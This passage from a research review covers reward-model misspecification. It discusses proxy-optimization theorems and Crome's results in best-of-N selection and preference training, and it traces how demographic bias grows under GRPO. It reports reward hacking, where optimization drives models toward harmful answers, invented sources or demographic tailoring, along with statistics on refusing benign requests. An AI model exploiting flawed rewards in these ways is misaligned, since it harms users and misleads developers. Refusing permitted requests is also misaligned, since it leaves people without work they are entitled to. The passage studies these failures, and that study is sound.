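Harm is also avoidable if the omitted attribute rises with the listed ones. A language model that learns to check its facts may also catch the sources it invented. If x and y always had to be equal in the example, raising accuracy would lead to (3.32, 3.32), the best possible answer. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the optimizer can always lower one attribute to raise another. But Neth notes that correlations between features can vanish under optimization, so a correlation in ordinary responses may not last. The first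 theorem suggests that this happens because ending the correlation frees resources for what the proxy measures.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy ignores the omitted attribute. Even a small weight on that attribute would change the example greatly. If the reward model scored x + 0.1y, the optimizer would stop at about (4.18, 0.86), with a quality of 5.05, even if sources could fall to −10. With a weight of 0.5, quality would be 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64. Training on listed flaws could therefore be very useful even if only a little of the improvement transfers to an unlisted flaw. If training instead pushed the weight to zero or below, as in the earlier example with citations, optimization would drive the attribute to its minimum.

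Even small errors in a reward can sometimes lead to bad behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that acts repeatedly and must pass through an intermediate goal to reach a valuable final one. If the proxy reward gives even a little credit for the intermediate goal, the agent that maximizes average proxy reward stays at that goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The developer can prevent the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes, or keep changing the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most. At (4, 2) in the example, a small amount of resources adds four times as much quality if it goes to sources instead of accuracy, so the developer should start scoring sources. Neth objects that this requires measuring the attributes, and people usually use a proxy because they can't. Repeatedly searching for a reward model's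 failures and retraining it is a practical version of the second remedy.

### Crome in best-of-N selection and preference optimization

Srivastava and colleagues had reward models choose among N responses to RewardBench prompts, then had GPT-4 compare the chosen responses. The table shows Crome's results against the plain reward model.

| N | Crome wins | Plain model wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
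|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.08% | 13.85% | 58.07% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.32% | 17.24% | 48.43% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.93% | 20.54% | 39.53% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.79% | 21.88% | 33.33% | 67% |

Crome's lead grows from 14 to 23 percentage points only because ties become rarer. At every N, it wins about two-thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties. Ties probably become rarer because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response, or a similar one, from a larger set. It is still a good sign that Crome's advantage persists as selection gets stricter. The results against RRM are almost identical: Crome wins 28.03% of comparisons and loses 14.13% at N = 4, and wins 45.46% and loses 22.01% at N = 32.

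These comparisons are relative, so they can't show whether either model's choices got better or worse as N increased. GPT-4 may also overlook some flaws that Crome's oracle never listed. Grade-school math problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are right or wrong. On those problems, Crome chose correct solutions more consistently than the other two models.

The researchers also used the reward models to label a language model's own responses for direct preference optimization, then tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2.

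| Reward model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate, unadjusted | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

Crome gained 7.5 points over the plain model on the adjusted measure but only 0.8 on the unadjusted one, where RRM did slightly better. The answers were only 4% shorter on average, so it isn't clear why the adjustment makes so much difference. The test is also fairly mild, because the reward model only ranks sampled responses and does not keep scoring new ones as the language model learns what earns a high score.

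### Harmful answers in best-of-N selection

The safety results are more informative because they include absolute rates. WildGuardTest contains harmful prompts, which a language model should refuse, and benign ones, which it should answer. For each reward model, the table shows how often the selected response to a harmful prompt was harmful. The last two columns show how often the selected response to a benign prompt was a refusal.

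| N | Harmful: plain | Harmful: RRM | Harmful: Crome | Refusals: plain | Refusals: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76% | 32.47% | 32.18% | 7.39% | 7.58% |
| 4 | 36.13% | 35.88% | 34.63% | 6.97% | 7.46% |
| 8 | 38.49% | 38.24% | 36.42% | 6.29% | 6.97% |
| 16 | 39.33% | 39.33% | 36.71% | 6.27% | 6.39% |
| 32 | 42.11% | 41.70% | 39.39% | 5.80% | 6.01% |

Crome has the lowest rate of harmful answers at every N, and its advantage over the plain model grows from 0.6 to 2.7 points. It refuses benign requests slightly more often than the plain model, but never by more than 0.7 points. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably describe this as a better trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals.

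But Crome's rate of harmful answers rises by 7.2 points between N = 2 and N = 32, compared with 9.4 for the plain model. By this measure, the repair removed only about a quarter of the increase.

The rise means that, even after the repair, the reward models tend to score harmful answers higher on these prompts. If their scores were unrelated to harm, the rate would stay about the same at every N, and if they reliably scored harmful answers lower, it would fall, because a larger sample is more likely to include a refusal. Refusals of benign requests also become rarer as N grows, so the reward models seem to reward doing what the user asked more strongly than they penalize harm. This resembles the trade-off in the theorem, since an answer to a dangerous request usually can't be both complete and harmless.

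Crome's safety improvement looks much larger on fixed pairs than in best-of-N selection. On RewardBench's safety section, it made 43% fewer errors than the plain model (12.9% instead of 22.5%), but on WildGuardTest with N = 32, it selected only 6% fewer harmful answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts are different and no reward model can select a safe answer if all 32 candidates are harmful. Still, a developer who relied on the pairs alone would probably expect a bigger safety improvement than best-of-N selection gives.

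### Demographic bias after 1,000 training steps

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026) follows a reward model's bias through a longer period of optimization. Demir, Shen and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. They trained a language model on pairs where this should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions. They started from a version of Qwen3-4B that they had fine-tuned on conversations that don't refer to people, and a Skywork reward model scored its responses.

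The language model was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to one prompt (16 here) and compares each response's score with the group's average. After 1,000 steps, its responses scored higher on separate prompts that don't mention demographics. But its yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, depended more on race and gender than before. Three language models that judged its open-ended answers also gave them lower ratings for equal treatment.

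The reward model was itself biased. It scored identical responses 0.243 higher on average under the white prompt of a pair than under the Black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. Most of this bias does no harm in GRPO, because adding the same amount to every response in a group leaves the comparisons between them unchanged. The harmful part is a smaller bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. This bonus rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to race or gender even when neither matters.

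The researchers tried four ways of correcting this during training, without changing the reward model.

| Method | How it works | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Makes the next-word probabilities similar under both prompts | Answers start out alike but drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Swaps the demographic words in a response and averages its scores under the two prompts | Scores of 10 and 2 beat scores of 5 and 5 |
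| Reward Expectation Matching | Makes the average scores for the two prompts similar | Scores under different prompts have no common scale |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Swaps the demographic words, then compares both sets of answers under the same prompt | Some answers still comment on race or gender unprompted |

All four methods slowed the growth of bias without stopping it, and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The last method got the best ratings for open-ended answers. In a further experiment that mixed in prompts where demographics do matter, the gap in yes-or-no decisions ended as large as with ordinary GRPO.

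BBQ, a standard multiple-choice bias test, did not detect the problem. The model trained with ordinary GRPO looked less biased on it than the starting model, although its open-ended answers had become worse on all four of the judges' criteria. Response Matching also did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, but one model trained with it described a female change management executive as a champion of gender inclusion and gave the male version a more general job description.

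The study doesn't prove that the reward model's bias caused the whole change, because the researchers didn't repeat the training with an unbiased reward model. The judges also agreed only modestly with each other. But the result shows that developers can't assume a small bias in the scores will stay small in the language model's behavior.

### Correcting the training or repairing the reward model

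A developer could instead target the bonus with neutral pairs. An editor would take a response to a prompt that mentions a woman, remove whatever was tailored to her gender, and label the original and the edited version a tie. Training on these pairs should reduce the bonus. It would not remove the general preference for white and male prompts, which cancels within each pair, but that preference also cancels in GRPO.

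Demir and colleagues did not test a repair of this kind. They cite earlier work that retrains reward models to ignore irrelevant attributes, and plan to develop such models themselves. Without a direct comparison, it isn't clear which approach would reduce the bias more.

A developer can reuse a repaired reward model for other language models and for best-of-N selection, whereas the four corrections need paired prompts in every training run. But the corrections act on the responses the language model is writing at that point in training. Augmentation pairs come from responses that existed before training, and optimization can lead to responses unlike any of them. A developer could use both approaches. Both require someone to name the attribute first, and the corrections also need a way to swap it, which is easy for "he" and "she" but hard for a subtle error in reasoning.

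Neither study tests a repaired reward model over a long period of reinforcement learning. Srivastava and colleagues went no further than selecting among 32 candidates and direct preference optimization, and Demir and colleagues used a reward model that they had not repaired. Researchers could train one language model against a plain reward model and another against a repaired one, then have people check samples from both every 100 steps for a flaw that none of the edits covered, such as invented sources. If invented sources became common with the plain reward model but not with the repaired one, the repair would have extended to a flaw outside the edits. If they became common faster with the repaired one, penalizing the covered flaws would have pushed the language model toward an uncovered one.
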